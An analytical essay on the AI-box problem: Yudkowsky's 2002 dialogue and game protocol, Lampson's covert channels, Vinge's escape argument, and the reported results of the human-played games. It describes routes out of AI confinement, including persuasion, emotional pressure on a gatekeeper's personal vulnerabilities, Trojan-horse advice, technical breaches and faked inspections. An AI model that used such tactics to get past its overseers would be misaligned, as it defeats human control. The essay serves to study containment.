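# Whether an AI limited to a text channel could talk people into giving it wider access

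## The claim and the terms it uses

One proposal for containing an AI that is not yet known to be safe is to run it on a sealed computer and let it communicate only by text with a human guard. The AI-box problem is the disputed question of whether the AI could persuade the guard to let it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, set out the dispute in 2002 as a dialogue between two unnamed speakers. Person1 asks why the builders should not keep the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to the original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. Person2 replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a transhuman AI, meaning one that thinks faster and better than people do, "would just convince you to let it out". Person2 adds that the strength of the box makes no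 difference, because "Humans are not secure." Person1 does not see how the AI could succeed, since Person1 could always say no. Person2 offers to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay Person1 $10 if the attempt fails.

The dialogue seems to be a composite of arguments Yudkowsky had been having for years. He introduced it with the line "Does this conversation sound familiar?" when he posted it on 6 July 2002 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. By December 1999 he was already writing there against "the AI-in-a-box faction". He wrote then that he would let the AI out at once because he was its friend, and he thought that anyone who didn't simply smash the box would probably be open to reason and come to agree. In the 2002 dialogue he still predicted that the guard would let the AI out, but his reason was now that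 a transhuman mind can overpower a human one.

### Confinement before the AI box

Computer scientists already used the term "confinement problem" for a different danger. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to its owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, the program could encode data in its bill, or vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, so that another program monitoring the machine's performance would pick up a signal. Lampson called the last of these a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended to carry information at all.

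Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought the rule "quite impractical", since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. His alternative was masking, in which the customer fixes in advance what may go into the bill and what load the program may put on the machine, and the operating system enforces those limits. If enforcement is too burdensome, a customer who can accept some leakage can cap its rate.

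None of this addresses the main threat in the AI box, which is that the AI might persuade its guard. Lampson's confined program must not transmit information to anyone "except its caller", but confinement doesn't restrict what it sends to the caller, and in the AI box the caller is the guard. Lampson recognized that a program might injure its customer by not performing as advertised. He set that problem aside because it had no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and remarked that the customer would at least have the bad output as evidence. Masking doesn't work for the AI box either, because a guard who dictated everything the AI could write would learn nothing from it.

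Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had argued that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he wrote, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time.

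Vinge offered the analogy without further evidence. In the escape it describes, the masters follow the prisoner's advice without foreseeing that it will free the prisoner. This is not quite persuasion, because they never decide to free anybody. A prisoner with millennia to spare could presumably design such advice very well. It's less clear how much thinking faster would help against a master who has resolved to say no, since the prisoner gets longer to choose each sentence but the master still reads only a few thousand of them.

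### What counts as getting out

In this report, a box is a computer system isolated from the world except for a narrow, supervised channel. A text-only channel carries only written messages between the AI and the people guarding it. The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the confined AI and has the power to release it. An oracle is an AI built only to answer questions, with no other way of acting. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, includes confinement in the definition, so every oracle in his sense is in some kind of box.

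Wider access means any permission, connection or resource beyond the original channel. Release is its most extreme form, in which the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to let the AI out. In October 2000, a contributor to the Extropians list who signed himself Dan described a smaller step. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up for good while it begged its captors for a little monitored access, "Just a web browser!" Under Yudkowsky's protocol for the games, a gatekeeper who granted that request would not have lost. Yudkowsky gives the example of a supposedly input-only internet link that can still send out web requests. A real AI could obviously use the link to escape, but the AI's side wins only when the gatekeeper decides to let it out.

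Granted authority is power to act that the responsible people deliberately gave an AI as part of its job. An assistant whose maker built it to read a user's email has granted authority to do so, while an AI that talks a technician into opening the same mailbox has wider access but no authority. The games deliberately leave out this difference, since Yudkowsky's protocol assumes that the gatekeeper has "the actual right to let the AI out, socially, not just the physical ability". He concedes that under lax security a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor who has a cellphone, but says that the games don't test this. A gatekeeper who gives in during a game therefore grants both access and permission, whereas in a real organisation the person able to give an AI access is often not the person entitled to do so.

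There are three ways out of a box, and only one of them runs through a gatekeeper's decision to open it:

- A knowing grant: the gatekeeper understands that the AI will go free and chooses to allow it.
- A trick: the gatekeeper does something without understanding that it frees the AI, such as building a device from its blueprint or taking Vinge's helpful advice.
- A technical breach: the AI gets through a flaw in the hardware or software, and nobody's consent comes into it.

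A security breach does not require superhuman intelligence. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities allowed an attacker to run code remotely.

The games test only whether the gatekeeper knowingly lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count, and neither does a gift with a hidden escape route. In July 2002 Yudkowsky told a list member who was thinking of ordinary role-play that such a Trojan Horse would probably be fair there, where both sides should have a chance of winning. The experiment didn't need to give both sides a chance, because finding that the AI's side had none would have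 been a fair answer to the question.

Because the protocol lets the AI's side lie, the line between a grant and a trick is less clear than it looks. The test is whether the gatekeeper knows that they are opening the box. A gatekeeper who frees an AI because it falsely promised to cure cancer has made a knowing grant, since they were misled only about what would follow. A gatekeeper who runs the "cure" and finds that it contained an escape program has been tricked. Under this test, access can be "voluntary" only in a rather weak sense, and Yudkowsky uses the word on the same page where he talks of taking over a human mind.

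*AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, divides the problem more simply into two challenges: stopping the AI from interacting with the world, and stopping it from convincing you to let it out. Tricks don't fit this division well. Vinge's prisoner, for example, acts on the world through people he has convinced of something other than letting him go.

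### Three claims in one argument

In the first few lines of the dialogue, Person1 says what developers should do, Person2 answers with what a transhuman AI would do, and Person1 then insists that there is "no chance" of giving in, which is a claim about what is possible. These are three separate disagreements, and someone can be right about one and wrong about the others. The possibility claim is that some message could get some gatekeeper to release the AI. The likelihood claim is that a capable AI would usually succeed. The policy claim is that boxing is therefore not worth doing.

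Yudkowsky meant the game to show that an AI could possibly talk someone into releasing it. People kept telling him that they could not imagine anything an AI might write that would convince them against their will, and he answered one sceptic on 7 July 2002: "The point of the AI-Box experiment is to show that they are wrong." One genuine case of release would establish the possibility, and no number of refusals could rule it out. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* adds that people who can't think of an argument that would convince them have only failed to find one so far, and one may still exist. That seems right, but it only removes a bad reason for confidence and doesn't supply such an argument.

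Taken literally, the possibility claim is also too easy to satisfy, because "some gatekeeper" includes people who are gullible, exhausted, or already think the AI should go free, as Yudkowsky did in 1999. Nobody needs an experiment to show that an AI could persuade them. The version worth testing is about a person who has firmly resolved in advance to refuse, as Person1 claims to have done.

To estimate how likely an AI is to succeed, we need to know how many gatekeepers played and how many gave way, how the organisers chose them, what they stood to lose, and how able the persuader was. Hal Finney, a list member whom Yudkowsky quoted in a reply of 8 July 2002, argued that if Yudkowsky could do this, a superintelligence "should be far more able to convince people". This is a nearly conclusive argument that an AI could succeed, since it could send the same words, though a person might take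 them differently from a machine. To show that success is likely, the argument also needs the premise that resistance keeps giving way as the persuader gets better. Perhaps it levels off instead, and some people refuse whoever is asking. Evidence on that would come from measuring persuasion across AI systems of rising ability and from the record of human impostors against trained staff, since a handful of games between volunteers can't supply it.

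The success rate also depends on how many tries the AI gets. If each conversation carried an independent 1% chance of release, a hundred conversations would carry a 63% chance. A capable AI might then fail in nearly every conversation but still usually succeed over the life of a project, and a two-hour game measures only the chance of success in one conversation. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because more conversations don't raise the chance of release if the gatekeeper would never give in.

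The policy claim is the most hastily argued. Another list member, Colin Hales, had suggested that an AI able to talk its way past its jailer would never be confined in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, and added that proposals for a bigger box, such as a sealed laboratory, are "moot" if one can clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. A few releases would show much less than that. Even a high failure rate would not by itself make boxing pointless, because a box that holds one time in ten is better than no box, provided that it takes little money or effort and nobody drops another precaution because of it. The LessWrong entry is pessimistic about boxing in the long run but still says it "may add some degree of safety". Armstrong goes further. He accepts that people remain open to traps and social engineering, but holds that oracles are "still strictly safer than general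 AIs". That is plausible if the AI is the same in both cases, but it fails if developers who trust the box build an AI they would otherwise not have dared to build.

Evidence for or against the policy has to be comparative. It would cover how much less useful the box makes the AI, how dangerous the realistic alternative is, and whether having a box makes people careless.

Another argument against boxing doesn't require the AI to persuade anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI whose computers were buried in a dozen metres of concrete would be safe and useless. Dan had made the same point in 2000, when he called an AI with no means of communication "a giant space heater". To get new technology out of the machine, somebody has to act on what it writes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this person Alice. She alone is allowed to talk to the AI, and she carries out steps that she doesn't fully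 understand, in effect serving as its arms and legs. They complain that readers mistake this for the claim that an AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They think a smart enough AI likely could, but their argument about Alice doesn't depend on it. In the terms used here, Alice is open to a trick, and the relevant evidence is whether people can check an AI's work before they act on it. The argument is weakest where checking is easy, as with a formal proof.

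Yudkowsky and Soares now regard the proposal as "quaint", because developers routinely connect their systems to the internet. Vinge had similarly expected that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, and that competition would favour machines without such rules. Developers' choices are not evidence about whether a box would contain an AI, but they do change who needs persuading. An assistant that can see a user's email, photos and calendar got that access through a product decision made before it had written to anyone.

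## The rules of the AI-box game

Yudkowsky played the game twice before he wrote down its rules, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Both times he was the AI player, the human who plays the part of the AI. The players had agreed beforehand only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. Afterwards he drew up a protocol as a guide for later games. He says he had voluntarily kept to its restrictions on the AI player, but wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's obligations sooner. The protocol therefore describes what he came to regard as a proper test, and is a less reliable guide to how the first two games went.

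The AI player and the gatekeeper have separate rules, and each set tests a different claim. Person2 claims that a mind could overpower a human one through text alone, so the AI player is restricted on the grounds that such a mind shouldn't need bribes or tricks. The gatekeeper's obligations test Person1's certainty of saying no, since anyone that sure should be able to sit and listen. Several of the rules look odd to a reader who expects a realistic laboratory, which Yudkowsky wasn't trying to reproduce.

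### What the AI player may not do

The AI player may promise anything inside the story, including "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but may not use real-world rewards or threats. Offering to pay the gatekeeper $100 after the game breaks the rule, and so does hiring thugs to threaten them. Without this rule, a rich player could win by bribery, which would not show whether talk alone can persuade a gatekeeper. The rule makes the AI player's job harder because the gatekeeper knows that every reward and threat is imaginary, whereas a real AI might be able to deliver what it promised. But the catastrophe a real gatekeeper would be trying to prevent is also imaginary in the game, so it isn't obvious that the rule makes the game harder overall than persuading a real gatekeeper.

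The scope of the ban is also unclear. The AI player might step outside the fiction and argue that a win for the AI would make the public take the danger seriously. That is a real-world consideration, although it involves no payment. In *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader thought that an argument of this general kind broke the rule, and that breaking the fourth wall went against the spirit of the game. Another thought it broke neither the letter nor the spirit, since the question is whether a smart enough being could find a convincing argument. The wording of the rule supports the first reader, but Yudkowsky's examples, which are all payments and violence, support the second.

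Such disputes go to the gatekeeper, who has the final word on the rules, although the AI player may argue for an interpretation. When Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, asked what would stop the AI player from lying when he agreed to the protocol, Yudkowsky pointed to this rule. The AI player has not won until the gatekeeper sends a message announcing the release, so he can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. Yudkowsky added that getting that consent "shows something in itself". The rule protects an honest gatekeeper well enough, but it doesn't protect outsiders from two players who agree on a false result.

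A dangerous blueprint or a limited internet link doesn't count as a win, so the AI player can't rely on some of the easiest ways out of a real box. This also makes a win harder to dismiss as a typing mistake.

Perhaps the biggest obstacle for the AI player is that the gatekeeper doesn't have to be reasonable. Yudkowsky permits "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced", and even lets the gatekeeper drop out of character. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a losing AI player's account on LessWrong, planned to answer every offer by saying it might well be true and refusing anyway. The commenter thought anyone who could do that properly would simply be bored for two hours. A member of staff at a real laboratory could use the same formula, but couldn't drop out of character because they wouldn't be playing a game.

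### What the gatekeeper has to put up with

The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for the agreed minimum time. Yudkowsky's rules forbid turning away from the terminal and listening to classical music. They also forbid arranging to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom, at least until the minimum time is up.

The gatekeeper must stay for at least two hours, but the game can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing. When Finney marvelled that anyone could change a committed person's mind in two hours, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the game against McFadzean had lasted around four. Extra time favours the AI player, who cannot lose while the gatekeeper is still curious. Some later players have treated two hours as the full length of the game. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, for example, describes a two-hour conversation that the gatekeeper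 wins automatically by never typing "you are out".

The game requires the gatekeeper to listen to the AI for a minimum time, whereas a real overseer could end a session at any point. But a useful AI would presumably talk to its overseers for months, and one long evening is a poor test of how much that could wear them down.

The game has one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to open the box. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to answer "advice" from imaginary friends, but may not consult real ones or make the AI talk to a simulated committee. Having a single gatekeeper fits the claim being tested, since Person1 in the 2002 dialogue was boasting about his own firmness, not an institution's. But this is the least realistic of the rules as a model of containment, at least if the laboratory is competently run.

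Players of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase discussed in a forum thread whether an AI could talk its way out. A member called Arenamontanus relayed a colleague's counterargument that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few succeed, because they face a system with checks and with sanctions for disloyal jailers. Another member, Decivre, remarked that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time and nobody gives them the keys. Byzantine Laser, in *The AI Box Experiment*, proposed leaving control of the AI's computers, and especially their outside links, to people with little or no contact with it. Arenamontanus answered that the AI might not need the keys if somebody ran its program on a connected machine or built what it described. That is a good objection to relying on that separation of roles, but it concerns tricks, which the game excludes.

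The AI player also decides how every test of the AI turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one. Both players then assume that it has, and the gatekeeper cannot reply that the cure killed all the patients. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper cannot learn anything by inspecting the source code, because the AI player supplies the findings. Yudkowsky assumes that an AI this advanced could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. The AI player can also decide how the builders made the AI, so the gatekeeper cannot declare that they programmed it to kill people.

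Without a rule like this, a gatekeeper could stall for two hours by demanding things that no human player can produce. But the rule also lets the AI player declare that a gatekeeper's conditions for release have been met. In *AI box experiment are people still interested*, a LessWrong thread looking for players, one reader was willing to free the AI in the distant future, once people understood how minds work. He realised that the AI player could announce that five billion years had passed and people now understood, and he guessed he would lose the bet after perhaps 20 seconds.

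Under the protocol he could still have said no, because Yudkowsky insists that the gatekeeper doesn't have to care about any of these facts. But then no evidence can matter, and the safe way to play is to refuse unconditionally. Person1's original plan instead committed him to opening the box if the evidence of safety was good enough. The game therefore favors gatekeepers who ignore evidence, while a real project would need people who can judge it.

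Real developers would also run their own tests, so they could find out whether a cure might fail without asking the AI. Another reader in the same thread was confident that boxing would work if developers could use every available method for examining and controlling a machine-learning model, but saw no convenient way to apply those methods to a human player. Yudkowsky assumes that the AI can fake every inspection, which means assuming that such methods fail. That may be right for a sufficiently advanced system, but the game doesn't test it.

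By default, the person playing the gatekeeper takes the role of someone who knows the AI project intimately and understands the theory of superhuman AI at least as well as the player does. If either player wants a more unusual scenario, such as an AI decoded from an interstellar signal, Yudkowsky suggests discussing it in advance.

### Money and secrecy

The handicap is the sum the AI player pays the gatekeeper if the AI is not released. It was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. It gives the gatekeeper a small reason to hold out and is the only real stake the protocol permits. Yudkowsky mentions an even bet as a harsher alternative, in which a gatekeeper who gave in would also pay. Both sums are far smaller than what a real overseer would have at stake, which might include a job and, if the warnings about AI are correct, much more.

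The players should announce the game and the handicap in a public forum beforehand. Afterwards the loser reports the result, so neither player can claim a victory that the other disputes. The loser is the gatekeeper if the AI got out and the AI player if it didn't. A gatekeeper who has a digital signature should sign the message.

Neither player may ever reveal more than the result unless both agree. One of the two reasons the protocol gives is that the players then need not worry about embarrassment over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's stubbornness. Secrecy probably helps the AI player more, since a gatekeeper who expected colleagues to read the conversation would have another reason not to give in.

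Yudkowsky's second reason for keeping the conversations secret was the effect on sceptics, who were left with no argument to examine. When a list member asked on 9 July 2002 to see the conversations, he refused because he didn't want people to read them and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced. He thought that people who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added, apparently as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", as though people had an administrator's login that opens everything.

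Replying to Yudkowsky on 8 July, Hal Finney wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been. They had said they were firm, but he asked why they wanted to keep the AI in the box and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed a public conversation before the game, in which third parties would put such questions to the gatekeeper and suggest reasons for holding out. He argued that readers would be more impressed by a later change of mind if they could see how determined the gatekeeper had been.

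Finney's proposal keeps the game itself secret, so it doesn't conflict with either of Yudkowsky's reasons for secrecy. It would give outsiders a record of the gatekeeper's initial position, which they badly lack. It might also change the result. People who have defended a position in public may be more reluctant to abandon it, while the AI player would see the gatekeeper's reasoning before the first message. Yudkowsky called the idea "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it next time. He added it to the protocol as a reader's recommendation, not a rule.

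### The 2013 revision

The best-known later rules come from Tuxedage, a LessWrong member who played several games in 2013. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he complained that Yudkowsky's protocol let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering the argument. He thought it also let the gatekeeper browse Facebook or chat elsewhere during the game. His own rules ban both. His second complaint is questionable, because Yudkowsky had already required the gatekeeper to "remain engaged with the AI". One-letter replies are harder to exclude under a protocol that permits simple refusal.

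Tuxedage said in the comments that he had designed these changes to be only marginally better for the AI, by removing the worst of the gatekeeper's techniques, but his account of his own play suggests that they mattered more. He prepared a script and relied on rapid arguments and contradictions that gave the gatekeeper no time to think, and he says that his rule requiring a reply helped him do this. He advises other AI players to remember that the gatekeeper has to answer them "but not vice versa". Staff in a real laboratory could take hours to answer a message.

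An AI player could abuse this lopsidedness. A reader in the thread for recruiting players pointed out that the AI player could leave the gatekeeper staring at a blank screen for half an hour, or send only insults and gossip, until the gatekeeper gave up. Another reader understood Tuxedage's rules to count any form of disengagement as a win for the AI. If so, an AI player could win without persuading the gatekeeper of anything. Yudkowsky's rules are much better on this point because they require the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily.

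One complaint in the same thread is that the AI player both narrates facts about the imaginary world and speaks for an AI that is free to lie, so the gatekeeper may not know which statements to take as fact. A gatekeeper named Alexei had a similar worry before he played Tuxedage. He feared that the AI would win by announcing a mathematical algorithm that compelled him to open the box. He and Tuxedage considered various restrictions on the backstory, including one in which the gatekeeper had found the AI's computer in a desert, but the list of rules kept growing. According to Tuxedage, they eventually let the gatekeeper decide the facts. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day it stayed in the box, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody dies.

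That goes too far the other way, because a gatekeeper who can abolish death in the scenario can avoid the AI player's argument. A neutral referee or a backstory agreed beforehand would be fairer than letting either player control the facts. Alexei kept the AI in the box, and Tuxedage later called the amendment a mistake, though he refused to use it as an excuse. He also regretted that Alexei had to leave as soon as the agreed time was up, and he resolved to find gatekeepers with at least four free hours for future games.

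Tuxedage's gatekeepers paid him, the reverse of Yudkowsky's arrangement. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper in one of his 2013 games, paid him $20 to play and owed another $40 if the AI got out. Alexei paid $300 and would owe another $750. Gatekeepers still save money by refusing to let the AI out, but the AI player no longer loses money by failing.

Tuxedage also kept his conversations secret, but he let a player from an earlier game read the log of his game against SoundLogic and confirm the result and that nobody had cheated. One commenter defended secrecy better than Yudkowsky did, arguing that the AI player would have used a different tactic on a reader who was unmoved by the one in the log, so that reader can't conclude they would have won. Secrecy also helps the AI player. Tuxedage believed he lost a later game because he had published hints about his strategy, and the gatekeeper in that game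 agreed.

### Variants that Yudkowsky left to others

Yudkowsky listed several other versions for future tests, and warned that anyone who wanted to try them was on their own:

- The AI must convince a committee of gatekeepers, either all of them or a majority.
- One gatekeeper plays a whole committee.
- The gatekeeper can physically free the AI but has no right to do so.
- Each member of a committee can free the AI, but they have the right to do it only when they act together. The AI may speak to any of them in secret, and that member may report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not.
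- The AI can also win by getting a Trojan Horse gift accepted, and a third party reads the chat to decide whether it has.

The third and fourth versions are the most interesting because they separate the power to open the box from permission to open it. In the fourth, the AI needs only one disloyal member, but any member it approaches in secret may tell the others. The Trojan Horse version needs a judge because a gatekeeper who has been tricked doesn't know it.

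Anders Sandberg, another member of the mailing list, proposed a version for a gaming group, with the AI on a computer link and the committee and public together in one room. He expected face-to-face discussion to be quicker and often more complex. Yudkowsky was interested but asked him to report the result as role-playing. Years later, a commenter on Tuxedage's post listed safeguards that would make Tuxedage's tactics less effective, such as compulsory breaks, a delay before any release, and a second gatekeeper who reads the transcript without the AI knowing. Other readers would search the transcript for lies, with orders to destroy the AI if they found one. A laboratory could easily adopt most of these precautions.

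The table sets the main rules beside the conditions that a real confined AI would face.

| Rule | Whom it helps | Real conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No real-world payments or threats | Gatekeeper | The AI may be able to carry out its offers and threats |
| Only a knowing, voluntary release counts | Gatekeeper | A trick or a technical breach also frees the AI |
| The gatekeeper may refuse without a reason or drop out of character | Gatekeeper | Staff can refuse, but they cannot treat the situation as a game |
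| The gatekeeper must talk for a minimum time | AI player | Staff can stop at any moment, but the AI may have months of conversations |
| One gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release | AI player | A laboratory can divide these among several people |
| The AI player dictates test results | AI player | Developers run their own tests, though an advanced AI might deceive them |
| The AI player pays a small handicap | Gatekeeper, slightly | Staff risk their jobs and possibly a catastrophe |
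| The conversation stays secret | Mostly the AI player | Colleagues can read every message |
| No one-letter replies or multitasking (Tuxedage) | AI player | Staff can answer when and how they like |

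## The games played and their results

### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky announced the results of his first two games to the Extropians list on 6 July 2002, in the same message as the dialogue between Person1 and Person2. Nathan Russell had let him out in March and David McFadzean in July. The message links to seven posts with details on SL4, another mailing list about superhuman AI. Yudkowsky had told people about his plan beforehand, and one of them later recalled predicting with high confidence that nobody would let him out.

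The only account of what the two gatekeepers believed before they played is Yudkowsky's, written about six years later in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. The first could hardly imagine any words that would make him break a firm resolution. The second, who was better known in the community, remembered that the first had given in but didn't think this proved anything. Yudkowsky asked him whether he believed that even a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him. After some serious thought, he said he couldn't imagine what it could say.

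Both men had promised secrecy, so neither could explain publicly why he changed his mind. Yudkowsky's only hint by the time of the essay was that he had used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". He added that he hadn't bribed anyone or otherwise broken the spirit of the game.

After the McFadzean game, Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who really wanted to box a transhuman AI and couldn't imagine one persuading them. People then began offering him thousands of dollars, in one example $5,000, if he could talk them into releasing him. This reversed the bet, because the gatekeeper now paid for giving in. The challengers seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that they couldn't be persuaded, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he broke his policy and played three more games.

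He won the first game, lost the other two, and then stopped playing. He wrote that he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose", and that defeat wrecked him that day and the next. He doesn't give dates for these games, but he had finished them by October 2008. According to a list a reader later compiled, the gatekeepers were Carl Shulman, who released him, and Russell Wallace and D. Alex, who didn't.

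Shulman has said more about his game than either of the 2002 gatekeepers. He intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. After the game, he still advocates boxing where it makes sense. He later told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone who had a real reason outside the game to hold out, and that beating Shulman had made him overconfident about the next two challengers.

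This makes the third game weaker evidence than the size of the bet suggests. If Shulman did ignore the money, Yudkowsky never beat a gatekeeper who cared much about losing it. Shulman's explanation of the two defeats is better informed than most, but it is still a guess, because he couldn't know what the other gatekeepers were thinking.

In 2013 a LessWrong member called D_Alex, presumably the gatekeeper who won the fifth game, replied to Tuxedage's refusal to publish a log. He suggested that Tuxedage was embarrassed by how weak the AI's argument looked in retrospect, and he gave the same explanation for every other secret log. If he was that gatekeeper, he had read Yudkowsky's arguments in full and thought little of them. But because he won, he is not the best judge of what might have persuaded the other gatekeepers.

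### Corwin's 26 games

Justin Corwin reported a much longer series on SL4 in the same month as the McFadzean game. According to the LessWrong entry on boxing, he played as the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. The entry describes the two men together as getting out on "many—but not all" occasions, so it doesn't give Corwin's own success rate.

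The more specific figures are second-hand. In a comment on Tuxedage's first post of September 2013, a reader recalled a series of games played by one person, and another reader suggested that the player was Corwin. The first reader called his own memory "extremely fallible" and said the player might have made everything up. As he remembered it, the gatekeepers probably came from outside the LessWrong community, and all but one let the AI out. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian who thought the field of artificial intelligence was immoral and, past a certain point, refused even to discuss release. If the player was Corwin and the memory is accurate, he got out in 25 of 26 games.

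That would be by far the most successful record of any AI player, and it would rest entirely on his own report. But some features of the series would help explain a high success rate. The gatekeepers had not come forward to say that no AI could persuade them, so many may not have been firmly resolved to resist. And without a time limit, a gatekeeper could not win simply by waiting.

The same reader recalled that Corwin had played several kinds of AI, including completely honest ones and some that he may have considered less intelligent than a human. The unfriendly ones got out faster on average. If that is right, the gatekeepers were not good at telling safe AIs from dangerous ones, although Corwin may simply have argued more freely when he didn't have to play an honest character.

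In the Eclipse Phase forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, Arenamontanus thought that a second successful AI player strengthened the case that even a persuasive AI of human ability is hard to contain. When a sceptical scientist asked why anyone should believe the games had taken place, Arenamontanus answered that he knew some of the people involved and that they were "very sincere". That is some evidence of their honesty, but nobody had checked a log. He agreed that someone should repeat the experiment properly and publish it where academics could cite it as more than an anecdote.

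### An AI player who lost and wasn't discouraged

On 9 October 2008 Yudkowsky started a thread titled "AIs and Gatekeepers Unite!". Two days later the blogger Ron Garret spent two hours playing an AI and failed to get out. In *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, Garret (2008) describes the game as more improvised drama than exercise in logic. He gave his AI a name, a personality and a long backstory, and tried to get the gatekeeper to take seriously the possibility that the AI was dangerous. He found playing the role emotionally draining.

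Garret, an amateur magician, also gave a new reason for keeping the games secret. He thought a gatekeeper who knew the plot in advance would feel its effect much less, as happens with a film or a magic trick. For the same reason, a log might not impress its readers even if the conversation had moved the gatekeeper.

After losing, Garret was still convinced that a transhuman AI would easily escape, and he suspected that he would eventually succeed too if he kept trying. He and the gatekeeper exchanged some emails after the game. Garret ended with what he called "one last sneaky trick" and hadn't heard from the gatekeeper since.

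Some readers took the silence as a sign that Garret had influenced his gatekeeper. When one of them put this to him about five years later, Garret said he didn't know whether he had, and that by the only objective measure he had failed. He had since talked to Yudkowsky and now believed that "the hard way" meant a straightforward argument for why releasing the AI would be good. This is Garret's inference, which Yudkowsky hasn't confirmed in the essay or on his page of rules.

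### Tuxedage's games in 2013

Tuxedage reported that his record at the end of 2013 was three wins and three losses. He won one of those games as the gatekeeper, so his record as the AI player was two wins and three losses.

Tuxedage lost the first of these games, which he wrote up in January 2013. His gatekeeper was a LessWrong member known as MixedNuts or Leotal. According to a later opponent, MixedNuts held out for about six hours. He had expected a battle of wits and afterwards called this "the wrong perspective entirely". Tuxedage had targeted a personal vulnerability that MixedNuts knew about but hadn't thought would matter. MixedNuts found the game emotionally wrecking, though probably worse for Tuxedage, and didn't expect to play gatekeeper again soon.

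Like Garret, Tuxedage took his defeat as a sign that winning was possible. He also called it "ridiculously easy", and then felt he should back up the claim by winning. By early September he had played twice more.

In the first of the two games, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper, under Yudkowsky's rules. The AI player was Fjoelsvider, a regular in the LessWrong chat room who believed that escaping was easy. About halfway through, Tuxedage decided to try persuading the AI to stay in the box, and he succeeded. Fjoelsvider conceded after an hour and 20 minutes of a possible two hours. This is the only game in the record that the gatekeeper won by persuading the AI. It counts as a win for the gatekeeper and should not have been included in the same total as an escape.

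Tuxedage's best-documented win was against SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game he had played as gatekeeper. SoundLogic paid to face Tuxedage because he couldn't imagine what argument might persuade him. The two were strangers. They exchanged about 12,000 words in roughly two hours and donated the winnings to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

Tuxedage studied his opponent's opinions and reasoning beforehand and drew up 30 to 40 possible approaches, a mix of arguments and emotional pressure, although he expected to have time for seven or eight at most. Halfway through, he abandoned the plan and improvised, which broke the mood he had built up. SoundLogic later told him that he had been close to giving in at that point. SoundLogic eventually gave in before Tuxedage had used the method he was saving for last. Tuxedage then spent nearly as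 long as the game had lasted making sure that SoundLogic was all right and discussing the game with him.

SoundLogic, the gatekeeper, said that Tuxedage had been far more clever and manipulative than he expected, and that the experience was worth the $40. When a reader asked soon afterwards whether he endorsed his decision to let the AI out, he answered that he wasn't completely sure, that the rules kept him from saying much more, and that he would be more interested in how he felt in a week or so.

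Tuxedage wanted to know whether he had won by skill or luck. He chose his next two opponents from the highest bidders and lost to both. One of them, Alexei, was an acquaintance who had called the earlier releases "weak sauce" because he thought it wasn't that hard to say no. Their game lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. Tuxedage said he had misjudged Alexei's personality even though they had met before. Alexei came close to giving in a couple of times, and he believed he would have lost without the change that let him decide the facts of the scenario.

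The next gatekeeper stayed anonymous and paid on the same terms. Their game took five hours and about 17,000 words. Having read Tuxedage's earlier posts, the gatekeeper guessed how much the games relied on scripts and used deception of his own to throw Tuxedage off. Tuxedage realised this only near the end. He then kept the gatekeeper talking past the allotted time, but couldn't recover.

The gatekeeper had planned to steer the conversation towards subjects he wouldn't take seriously. This worked for a long time, until Tuxedage found a way to make him care about the outcome and he had to start thinking about the arguments. He recognised what was happening just in time, partly because of hints Tuxedage had published.

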